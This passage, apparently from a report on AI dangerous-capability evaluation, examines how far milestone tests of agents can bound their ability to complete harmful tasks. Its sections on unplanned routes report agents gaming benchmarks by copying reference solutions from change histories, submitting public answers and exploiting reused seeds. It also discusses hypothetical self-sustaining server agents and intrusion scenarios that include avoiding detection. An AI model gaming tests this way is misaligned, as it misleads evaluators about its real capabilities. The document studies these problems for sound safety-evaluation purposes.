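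Expert best-of-N did much worse: its estimates were too low on every task and bore little relation to the observed rates. On the doubling task, where the agent only has to keep doubling a number, the model succeeded in 96 of 100 runs, but the estimate was 0.4%. The researchers made just three assisted runs per task. They left out any that failed despite the help, which should have pushed the estimates up.

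They also tried a variant in which the expert counts how many of ten sampled actions would make progress and uses that share as the step's success rate. It gave 98% for the doubling task and 30% for the debugging task, both close to the strict rates, but only 24% for the freon task, where the strict rate was 58%. Counting useful actions is clearly better than penalizing by rank, but it still assumes that the agent fails after any action the expert rejects, when an agent can recover from a bad step.

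### Two parts at 5% each

Even without alternative paths, a product can be too low if the agent tends to pass the parts on the same occasions. Suppose evaluators test two necessary parts of a task separately and the agent passes each 5% of the time. If the two results are independent, the agent passes both 0.25% of the time. If it always passes both on the same occasions, it completes the task 5% of the time, which is twenty times as often. If it never passes both on the same occasion, it never completes the task. The separate pass rates are 5% in all three cases, so they don't determine how often the agent completes the task.

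Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the general formula for two parts. If the success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between the results is *ρ*, then

P(both) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If each of two parts succeeds 5% of the time, the probability that both succeed is 0.0025 + 0.0475*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their successes. A correlation of 0.1 raises this probability to 0.73%, nearly three times the product of the two rates. When successes are rare, a correlation that evaluators would struggle to detect in a short test can therefore account for most of the probability. The possible error grows with more parts. For ten parts at 5% each, the product is about one in ten trillion, but the true probability can still be as high as 5%.

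Parts succeed or fail together when their results depend on the same thing. The server agent might do well or badly at every part depending on whether it happens to start with a good plan. A skilled user might write a prompt that helps at every stage, or a website that the agent needs twice might work only on some days.

Multiplying the probability of passing the first part by the probability of passing the second *given that the agent has passed the first* always gives the probability of passing both. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent whose two steps both succeed when the same coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying their separate rates gives 1/4. But if the first step has succeeded, the coin must have landed heads, so the second is certain to succeed and the correct probability is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

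The milestone method is meant to measure these conditional rates, but whether it does depends on the prepared start. Suppose the server agent finds a good plan in one run out of 20 and then passes both of two milestones, while in the other 19 runs it passes neither. If evaluators continue from one of its own successful runs, the plan is already in its notes, so it passes the second milestone every time and the product is 5%, which is correct. If they start it from a clean account that a person prepared, it has to find a good plan again, so it passes the second milestone 5% of the time and the product is 0.25%. Continuing from the agent's own run would not help if passing both milestones depended on something outside the saved record, such as a website that was working that day and is down the next.

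Starting each step from a clean state can also make the estimate too high, because the agent doesn't have to build on its own earlier mistakes. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 programming tasks of 5 to 15 steps. Each step begins with the code the agent has written so far, so mistakes carry forward. Most of the graders also retest earlier behaviour, so a fault left in the code can make the agent fail later steps too. An evaluator who began each step from a correct reference solution would miss that effect.

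### How far off is the product in practice?

In the largest comparison, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests to simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models attempted subtasks individually and in chains of up to 20, and passed 92.9% of the individual subtasks. Multiplying each model's pass rates for the subtasks in a chain predicts that the models would pass 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains, but they passed 74.4%.

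That comparison leaves out two of the eleven long chains, which no model passed. With those included, the observed rate falls to 60.9%, still well above the prediction. For chains of two, the predicted and observed rates were almost equal (84.4% and 84.3%), and the gap widened as the chains got longer.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the 33-point gap, and both are reasons that multiplying the rates would have given the wrong answer. One is common cause, since a model that copes with the early part of a simulated service tends to cope with the rest. The other is that the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. In the 20-subtask chains, the median successful run made just 14 calls to the service, so agents evidently skipped much of what the single tests had required. This is the problem of the unplanned path again. The study does not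 show how much of the gap is due to each explanation.

Direct measurements of dependence are rarer. Lin and colleagues measured it in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. With both models they tested, an agent that had made no mistakes so far was more likely than average to get the next step right, and for sequences longer than a few steps, multiplying the separate success rates always gave too low a probability of success. In chains of questions and answers, they found dependence in only one of four conditions, where it was barely distinguishable from zero. They suggest that dependence is stronger when later steps use the results of earlier actions, which is also the case in most dangerous tasks.

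Recovery also raises the true rate, because many tasks do not require a perfect run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives, as a baseline only, the common illustration that an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has less than an even chance of getting 69 steps right in a row. The paper also describes an agent that can be on track, in error or beyond recovery. If this agent goes wrong on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten errors on the next step, it has about a 93% chance of not being beyond recovery after 69 steps. In this model, long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate, which a test that stops at the agent's first mistake does not measure.

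### Retries and saved progress

These figures are all for a single attempt at the whole task. Someone who wants to cause harm can usually try again, and their chance of eventual success depends on how much they lose with each failure. The server agent might lose everything when it fails, for example if the hosting company bans it and freezes its money. Or it might keep its money and account and need to repeat only the step that went wrong.

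Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out how much this matters when the test record contains no successes, which they call a clean sheet. Suppose the task has *k* milestones with success probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, and the agent makes *B* *step attempts* in total, each an attempt at one milestone.

Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the start. To complete the task, it then needs *k* successes in a row, beginning with the first milestone. This winning streak can end at attempt *k* at the earliest and at attempt *B* at the latest, so there are *B* − *k* + 1 places where it could fall. The probability that it falls in any particular place is at most *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ. Adding up these probabilities gives an upper limit:

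P(completion within *B* attempts) ≤ (*B* − *k* + 1) × *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₖ.

If the agent keeps its progress, the successes no longer have to be consecutive. It completes a task with four milestones as soon as any four attempts have succeeded. In ten attempts, there are seven places for a streak of four but 210 ways to choose four attempts, so the corresponding bound is thirty times higher.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a record that the DeepMind team had published. Two early Gemini models had each failed ten out of ten attempts at every one of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, this record excludes only those rates that would produce forty failures in a row less than one time in forty. If the four rates are equal, the highest one that survives solves

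(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 1/40, so *p* ≈ 8.8%.

The 8.8% limit per milestone is much lower than the 31% limit that ten failures at a single milestone would give at the same confidence. This is because an agent with a 31% chance at every milestone would be extremely unlikely to fail all forty attempts. The product of the four rates is at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

If every failure means starting again, the chance of completion stays at or below 1% as long as (*B* − 3)/16,600 is no more than 1/100, which allows up to 169 step attempts. This simple bound is slightly too cautious, because a failed try uses up attempts at which no new streak can begin. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports a limit of only 10 attempts.

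The chance of completing the whole task can depend heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose an agent has an 8.8% chance at each milestone, which is consistent with the record, and gets 185 step attempts. Its chance of completing the task is just under 1% if every failure sends it back to the start, but more than 99.9% if it keeps its progress.

More testing helps a lot in one case and very little in the other. The table uses the simple bound for an agent that has to start again, and shows how many step attempts the agent can make while its chance of completion stays at or below 1%.

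| Failures at each of four milestones, no successes | Attempts covered if each failure means starting again | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Most real tasks probably lie between the two columns. An agent tends to keep money, passwords and installed programs after a failed step, but it may lose everything if a defender detects it. Even a little saved progress changes the answer. If the agent could save its progress only at the halfway point, after the second milestone, the same kind of counting would support 20 attempts after ten failures at each milestone, much nearer to 10 than to 169. An agent that works on a copy of its target may be able to save its progress at any point. A probability for one complete attempt doesn't show how much progress survives a failure or how many attempts the agent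 gets. The DeepMind team put the chance for this task below 1 in 2,700, and a rate of exactly 1 in 2,700 would give a 31% chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts.

Averaging over different targets also makes it harder to calculate the effect of retries. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, imagine a set of tasks in which the agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of them and 80% of the time on the rest, so that its average is 35%. Treating every task as a 35% chance gives an 88% chance of success within five tries. The correct figure is 75%, because the agent's chance on a hard task stays at 20% on every try. However, an attacker who could recognise and choose an easy target would have an 80% chance on the first try. More attempts at the same tasks make the estimates of these rates more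 precise, but they do not show how the agent would do on targets that the evaluators left out.

### What the certificate takes for granted

The limits of 185 and 10 attempts assume that the agent does not skip milestones or take other routes, and that its chance of success on the next attempt is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened so far. The second assumption fails if the agent learns from its failures or if a common cause affects several steps. Suppose that a hidden circumstance is present in 5% of campaigns, and that every step succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. Fresh tests of each of two milestones will show a 5% success rate, but the agent will complete both within two attempts in 5% of campaigns, not the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the two rates. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the test record cannot show whether these assumptions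 hold, and that prepared starts may not resemble the situations an agent gets itself into.

The bound also depends on how evaluators divide up the task. With ten failures at each milestone and a return to the start after every failure, the simple bound covers 8 step attempts for a task with three milestones, 169 for one with four, and 222,455 for one with six. Evaluators could get a far more reassuring result by cutting the same task into smaller pieces. Going from four milestones to six would involve more tests, but most of the gain would come from multiplying by two more small numbers. If one weakness, such as an inability to read error messages, causes the failures at several milestones, those milestones are a single obstacle and the extra factors are unjustified.

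However the milestones depend on one another, an agent cannot complete the whole task more often than it passes the hardest milestone, as long as the measured rates are right and there is no other route. If its chance of completing the task in one try were above 8.8%, its chance of passing each milestone would be too, and it would have failed all forty tests less than one time in forty. The DeepMind record therefore supports a limit of 8.8% per complete attempt with no assumption about dependence. Multiplying across the milestones, which assumes that their failures do not share a cause, lowers the limit to 1 in 16,600, nearly 1,500 times smaller, with no additional tests. Evaluators who publish the smaller number should publish the larger one next to it and give their reasons for thinking that the failures had separate causes.

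## How can a model do the whole task without a skill it lacks?

The 8.8% limit, like every limit that evaluators calculate from a list of milestones, assumes that there is no other route. The second term of the bound accounts for other routes. It is the probability that the model can complete one without the skill it failed to show. To estimate it, evaluators have to know what kinds of workaround exist and how likely they are to have overlooked one.

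### Seven kinds of workaround

An agent can use a tool in place of a skill it lacks. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked language models to count how often a given character occurs in a paragraph. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on only 15% of the paragraphs, even with five tries at each. An agent that can run code could instead count the characters with a one-line program. A skill that a model needs when working alone may therefore be unnecessary when it has tools.

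A person or another model can also supply the missing part, which may be small. RAND, an American research organisation, gave people chatbots and eight hours to attempt a set of capture-the-flag problems, and they almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same problems to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. It solved each in under an hour, and the human in charge did little except work around processes that had stopped responding. A novice can do that, but without anyone there the run might have ended the first time a process stopped responding.

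*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures how much this kind of help improves the performance of models that handle images as well as text. The paper splits each task into prerequisite questions and adds them to the prompt, with or without answers. Two models averaged 0.53 with no help, 0.58 with the questions alone and 0.71 with the questions and correct answers. Wrong answers occasionally helped too, perhaps because the accompanying questions pointed the model in a useful direction.

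Another agent may already have done the part that the model can't do. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use another model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. They warn that agents may be able to exploit partly repaired systems faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. Our server agent would benefit in the same way if it found a server that an earlier agent had rented and left logged in. That would give it an unplanned prepared start, so its failures at the earlier milestones would no longer matter.

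Many attempts can replace skill. Someone who has forgotten a suitcase's three-digit code can open it without knowing how to pick a lock by trying all 1,000 codes, which takes about 83 minutes at five seconds each. This works when each attempt takes little effort, failures do no lasting damage, and success is easy to recognise. CSIS describes a harmless case from biology, in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The model could be wrong most of the time because the researchers had a laboratory that could identify the few successes.

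An agent that is free to choose its target can look for one where the skill is not needed. Suppose the server agent cannot receive the text-message codes that hosting companies send to new customers, and that one company in fifty does not send them. If the agent tries 100 companies chosen at random, the chance that it finds at least one of these is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A model tested on a single typical company would fail almost every time. It cannot use the workaround if the harm depends on one particular target.

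Features of the environment can also make a skill unnecessary. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a task in which an agent had to find an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best design, with 60 comparisons, was public. The agent submitted it, showed no sign of having searched for a design itself, and received full marks. The paper also cites a report from the developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, that agents had tailored their work to random seeds that the judging program reused. Such work can score well without being good in general. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, models also obtained information that helped them cheat on an evaluation.

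Finally, a model may have a strength that people lack. Few people remember the published solutions to hundreds of logic puzzles, but a language model's training data may include all of them many times over. A skill list based on how people say they solve such puzzles would include reasoning steps that the model can replace with recall.

### Do models solve problems when they fail the parts?

Researchers have tested this by asking models a whole question and, separately, its parts. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) used 1,000 questions that each seem to require two facts. One asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. A reader would first identify the film, *End of Days*, and then look for the year. Tang and colleagues split every question into two such sub-questions, checked them by hand, and gave three question-answering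 systems the whole question and both parts, along with ten Wikipedia paragraphs.

The systems often answered the whole question correctly but failed one of its parts. This happened in 50% to 60% of the questions they got right when only exact matches counted as correct, and in 38% to 49% with more lenient marking. One system named the wrong film, *True Lies*, and still gave the right year. Tang and colleagues attribute such cases to local pattern matching, since the system could find the year by looking for the band's name in the text.

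An inability argument depends on how often a system succeeds at the whole task after failing a part. We can calculate this from the counts that Tang and colleagues published. With lenient marking, the three systems correctly answered between 67% and 77% of the whole questions, and still answered between 60% and 73% of those where they had failed the first part. Failing to identify the film was thus almost no evidence that a system would get the year wrong. Failing the second part, which has the same answer as the whole question, was much stronger evidence, because the success rate then fell to between 29% and 46%.

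These systems were far weaker than today's models. A later study, *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), introduced ConsisEval, a benchmark of 732 pairs of problems in code, mathematics and following instructions. The harder problem in each pair requires all the steps or knowledge needed for the easier one, and more. For example, the easier problem asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the harder one asks how many windows there are if every bedroom has two. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, also solved the easier problem 92.2% of the time when it had solved the harder one.

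This figure looks reassuring, but it is again the reverse of what an inability argument requires. The probability of solving the harder problem after failing the easier one is

P(harder | failed easier) = P(harder) × (1 − P(easier | harder)) / (1 − P(easier)).

For GPT-4 Turbo on code, this gives 0.808 × 0.119 / 0.145, or about 66%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other published results.

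| Model and subject | Solved the harder problem | Solved the easier problem | Solved the easier, given the harder | Solved the harder after failing the easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, code | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Llama 2 7B, code | 10.2% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 4% |
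| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 4.7% | 34.3% | 57.9% | 3% |

When GPT-4 Turbo failed the easier mathematics problem, it would still solve the harder version in nearly four cases out of five. This does not mean that it could count windows without counting bedrooms, because the calculation treats each attempt as a separate draw with a fixed chance of success. A model that solves the easier problem nine times in ten will sometimes fail it and then solve the harder one. Most of these failures are probably slips by a model that has the skill, so they belong to the first term of the bound, and more attempts at the easier problem would expose them. A model with a workaround would fail the easier problem every time and still solve the harder one, but these averages do not show how many pairs fit that pattern.

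Malek and colleagues found a clearer case of models succeeding without the expected skill. They collected 97 well-known logic puzzles and changed each one slightly to make the answer obvious. One original puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both take the third colour, and the puzzle asks whether all the chameleons can become the same colour. They can't, but proving it takes some mathematics. In the easy version, there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% of the original puzzles but only 63% of the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of the originals and 74% of the easy versions.

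Memory evidently explains part of the models' success on the originals. Many of their wrong answers to the easy versions repeated reasoning that was correct only for the original. Every model did better when 64 of the easy versions kept their logic but had a new setting, such as football fans instead of chameleons. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. So the models were better at the simple skill than the first test showed, and they needed less of the difficult skill than their scores on the originals suggested.

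These results weaken a common assumption behind simplified tests, that a model which fails an easy version of a task will also fail the real one. The assumption is least reliable when the real task is famous and the easy version resembles it. The results do not show that a model skipped a necessary step, because an easy version is not strictly a part of the original puzzle.

Newer work also finds that getting the answer right and getting the steps right don't always go together. In *SCOP* (2025), models sometimes answered a question about a text correctly after choosing the wrong supporting sentences. For GPT-4o, this was over seven times as common when it had to infer the answer as when it only had to locate it. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares models' direct answers with those they reach through a series of smaller questions. Even for frontier models, the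 two agree only about 70% of the time. Both answers are wrong in about two-thirds of the disagreements, so on roughly one question in ten, one method succeeds and the other fails. The successful method is not always the direct one.

Some of those cases are faults in the smaller questions. *Operadic consistency* (2026) gives an example about the birthplace of Eutychides, an ancient Greek. Asked directly, a model gave the correct answer, "Greek mythology". Asked in two steps, it correctly named the town, Sicyon, but then answered the second question with the region where Sicyon lies. The direct answer probably came from a shortcut, a general association between ancient Greek names and Greek mythology. But the second question was ambiguous, so an evaluator who took the wrong answer to it as proof of a missing skill would have been misled by its wording.

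### Agents that take the unplanned route

Agents have more room for workarounds than models that only answer questions, because they can search files, run programs and change their surroundings. Shao, Chen and colleagues argue that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success on the test requires that capability. They audited 2,385 records of runs from 15 benchmarks and found evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of the records from one benchmark, Frontier Science. Where they could compare scores on the same task with and without the shortcut, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 to the score, where 1 is full marks.

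Such a shortcut does not prove that the agent lacked the skill. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 successful runs for passes obtained by deliberately exploiting the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, agents could often find the reference solution in the project's change history. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had at least one such pass on 36 of the 49 tasks it passed. Its successor, Fable 5.1, had one on only 4 of the 36 it passed. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks, and Fable 5 had exploited the test on 12 of those 13. On these tasks, the shortcut may well have been the only way either model could pass.

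OpenAI's models show the opposite pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the test on 71 of 104 tasks and the later GPT-6 Astra on none of 96, yet GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks. It could evidently do most of the repairs properly. Luo and colleagues caution that the set-ups differed between models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the shortcut.

A real target may not offer the same shortcuts as a test. A company under attack does not keep an answer key in its files, but it may have careless employees, forgotten accounts and old machines that a simulation leaves out. These audits show that agents often take an unplanned route when one is available. An evaluation without such routes cannot show how many exist in the real world.

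### Out of sight, out of mind

People who list routes tend to underestimate how much is missing from the list. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises the results. One group of students saw the full tree, with six named causes and a seventh category for all other problems. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named causes removed. Everyone estimated how many out of every 100 failures belonged in each category.

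If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the share of the removed causes to "all other problems". The table compares what they did with what the answers on the full tree imply.

| Group and causes removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
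| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students made only 16% of the necessary adjustment with the first pruned tree and 28% with the second. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, made 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. Expertise seems to have helped somewhat, although there were only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

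In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An evaluator would make the same mistake by concluding that a harm is unlikely because the agent cannot complete any route on a short list. Adding a line for "any other route" would help only partly, because people in these experiments underestimated "other" by a factor of two to three. An evaluator who puts the chance of an overlooked route at 5% might therefore consider whether 10% or 15% is more realistic. The factor is not a constant, since it was measured with around half of the tree removed. It could be larger for evaluators, because nobody has as much experience of AI agents carrying out attacks as people have of cars that won't start.

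*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper) also reports that people judged a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Evaluators usually divide the expected route into many milestones and may give all the workarounds a single line, so this layout could draw attention away from the workarounds.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for the underestimate. People may find it harder to think of causes that are not on the page, they may be unsure which causes belong under "other", or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A warning that the list is incomplete might correct misplaced trust, but it would not help people think of a route that has never occurred to them.

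Experts also overlook ways that a single cause can remove several obstacles at once. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers had meant the systems to be independent, but the cables were not kept apart. Evaluators make the same mistake if they dismiss a workaround because it requires a funded account, a working login and somebody to install the program, when one willing accomplice could provide all three.

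### The multiple-stage fallacy and its critics

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making any event look improbable. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2% (1/64). By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

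Yudkowsky identifies three errors in this kind of reasoning. People don't raise the probability of the later stages enough after assuming the earlier ones succeeded, which is the problem of dependence between milestones again. They also forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage, so not every item on the list has to happen. Finally, they tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the range, so listing enough stages can drive the product towards zero. For example, twelve stages at 70% each give 1.4%.

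Neglected alternatives matter more as the list gets longer. Suppose that each of six stages has a 50% chance by the expected method, and that whenever this fails, some other method works 30% of the time. Each stage then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65%, and the whole has a probability of

0.65⁶ ≈ 7.5%.

This is nearly five times the 1.6% that the expected methods give. Each alternative is unlikely to work, and an evaluator could easily have left it out as a minor detail.

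Yudkowsky had attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the preservation of bodies at low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, and that he had excluded alternative paths because one path seemed far more likely than the others, including the ones people had suggested to him. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

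Kaufman is right that multiplying the probabilities is not the mistake. The product is correct if every stage is necessary and each probability takes the earlier successes into account. Even the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* calls the fallacy "purported" and allows that a low initial estimate for Trump may have been reasonable. So the dispute is about whether a particular task has only one practical path. Kaufman looked for other paths and asked people for suggestions, which is better evidence than a bare list of stages. But he also reduced his allowance for "other" problems because these discussions made him more confident that the list was complete. The fault-tree experiments are a reason to be cautious about that kind of confidence.

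### When a step has no substitute

Some tasks have steps that nobody knows how to avoid. CSIS gives the example of nuclear weapons. A model may explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot provide the uranium, the centrifuges or the specialised facilities. Tools, helpers and repeated attempts cannot replace the material. A novice with a very capable model therefore cannot build a weapon unless they can get the material elsewhere.

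This argument depends on the actor as well as the model. CSIS compares an actor's resources to a ladder that may already be partly built. A state with nuclear scientists and a civilian programme already has many of the rungs, and AI may help it with some of the rest. The state needs the material as much as the novice does, but the model doesn't have to supply it.

Physical skill may be another such step. The laboratory trial that CSIS cites found no significant benefit from AI, possibly because good advice cannot replace hands-on practice.

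A workaround has its own steps, and the model may lack the skills for those too. If the server agent cannot rent a server because it gets stuck on sign-up pages, it could get stuck again when it tries to hire a freelancer, since the freelancing website probably has a sign-up page as well. It would then have to describe the job, agree on a price and check the work. An evaluator who counts the freelancer as a second chance without testing these steps overestimates the second term of the bound.

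Other workarounds are impractical because they take too much time or money. Trying every code opens a suitcase with a three-digit lock within 83 minutes, but could take 158,000 years with a twelve-digit lock. Paying for help, searching for an easy target and testing hundreds of candidates also take money or time, and they give a defender more chances to notice. But an evaluator can rule out a route on these grounds only for actors who lack the necessary time or money, and costs in AI can fall quickly. The evaluator should state the budget above which the route becomes practical.

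### How to search for routes

The most direct way to find workarounds is to give the agent the goal, tools and a generous budget, leave the method open, and grade only the outcome. Evaluators then read the successful runs to see which skills the agent did without. Højmark and colleagues found unplanned paths this way when they graded only final answers. If an agent would use a particular workaround successfully in 5% of its runs, 59 independent runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Rarer workarounds need more runs. An agent that usually succeeds by the expected route may seldom try anything else, and its success by that route doesn't show whether other routes would work.

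Evaluators can correct for this by blocking the expected route. For the server agent, they could make every rental page reject its application and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent still gets the program running for a month, renting was not necessary. If it fails, they learn that it could not find another route in that environment with that budget.

Routes are hard to block completely. Luo and colleagues describe repairs to benchmark tasks that stopped a recorded shortcut but left the agent another way to get the same protected information. They therefore replay the old shortcut, run the agent again, and audit any new passes by the original standard. In three case studies, none of the new attempts against the final repairs reached the protected information, and every remaining pass was legitimate. They want to keep the expected skill necessary, whereas an evaluator looking for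 workarounds wants to know whether it already is. Both have to block access to the resource itself, rather than just one path to it, and then let the agent try again.

An agent's failure to find a way around a missing skill is weaker evidence that none exists if nobody asked it to look. Luo and colleagues review several projects that deliberately search for shortcuts. One of them, BenchJack, scored nearly full marks on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. In another, an attacking agent looked for loopholes in 1,968 tasks and could exploit 16% of the tasks from their descriptions alone. A third, ImpossibleBench, changes tasks so that no solution can meet both the written requirements and the tests, so any pass must use a shortcut. A similar design could test whether a skill is necessary by removing everything the skill would act on and checking whether any run still succeeds.

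People can find routes that no simulation contains. Experts should list them independently before they see each other's work, because a shared list will lead everyone to the same routes. Evaluators can then use the overlap between lists to estimate roughly how many routes are missing. Suppose one expert lists eight routes, another lists six, and four appear on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's routes. If she also found half of all routes, there are twelve in total, and since the two lists contain ten different ones, about two are missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate will be too low if both experts tend to think of the same obvious routes, which is likely, so evaluators should choose people with different backgrounds. For example, a fraud investigator may think of borrowing or buying access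 where a security engineer thinks of breaking in.

These methods can give a figure for the second term, but only for routes the search could have found. If the agent fails all 59 runs in which the expected route is blocked, its success rate by other routes in that environment is below 5% at 95% confidence. But if the environment contained no other people, no abandoned servers and only one hosting company, those failures provide no evidence about hiring a freelancer, inheriting another agent's work or finding an easier company. Evaluators have to estimate the chance of success by those routes separately and add it to the bound.

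## Does passing every part show that a model can do the whole?

Suppose the server agent now passes every subtask. From a prepared start each time, it earns a month's rent, rents a server, installs the program, and keeps it running for thirty days. The evaluators can no longer point to a missing skill as evidence that it cannot do the job. But they have not shown that it can, because the job requires it to do all four subtasks in sequence with no help in between.

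Left alone for the month, the agent might earn the money and then spend it on advertising before the rent is due. It might rent the cheapest server, which would pass the rental test but have only half the memory the program needs. It might save a password in a file on the second day and fail to look there on the ninth. After a crash, it might wipe the whole machine to repair one program. None of these mistakes would show up in the four separate tests.

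### What separate tests leave out

Anyone who sets a subtask does some of the agent's work for it. If the agent is instructed to rent a server, it doesn't have to work out that renting one is the right next step. An agent given a capture-the-flag problem already knows that the system has a weakness to find. On AISI's simulated corporate network, by contrast, the agent faces about 20 machines in four sections and has to work out where to go.

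According to Irregular, an agent carrying out this kind of intrusion must keep track of which passwords open which machines, choose between moving on and searching further where it is, change its plan when an action fails, and notice when its picture of the network has become wrong. Short tests end before small errors can build up, or before a promising path turns out to be a dead end. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk of real operations. But such tests seem to overestimate the danger of a model that is good at single tasks but bad at combining them.

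Good results on the parts do support a guarantee, but only under strict conditions. Let *f*₁ to *f*ₙ be the agent's failure rates on the *n* parts, and let *j* be the probability that it fails at something no part covers, such as choosing what to do next. A run can fail only if one of these failures occurs, and the probability of at least one is never more than the sum, so

P(whole task) ≥ 1 − (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ) − *j*.

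The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, provided that no part is harder in a real run than in its test. If *j* is zero, an agent that fails each of 32 steps 1% of the time will finish at least 68% of its runs. If it fails each step 5% of the time, the failure rates add up to more than 1 and the bound gives no guarantee, although the agent would finish about 19% of its runs if the failures were independent. Component tests do not measure *j*, so evaluators who have only those tests cannot set any lower bound on the agent's ability to do the whole task.

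### The composition gap

In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in about 80% of its attempts at isolated tasks in two of three groups. In one task, it diagnosed a flaw in a custom cryptographic protocol and wrote a program that recovered the protected text. But it completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. Irregular calls this a "composition gap". It attributes the failures to unreliable sequencing and adaptation over a long interaction rather than to missing techniques, though it adds that other scaffolds might have brought out more capability.

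Two later OpenAI models did much better on the full scenarios, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: simulated network attacks | 79% | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: avoiding detection | 49% | 51% | 52% |
| Full scenarios | 0% | 27% | 59% |

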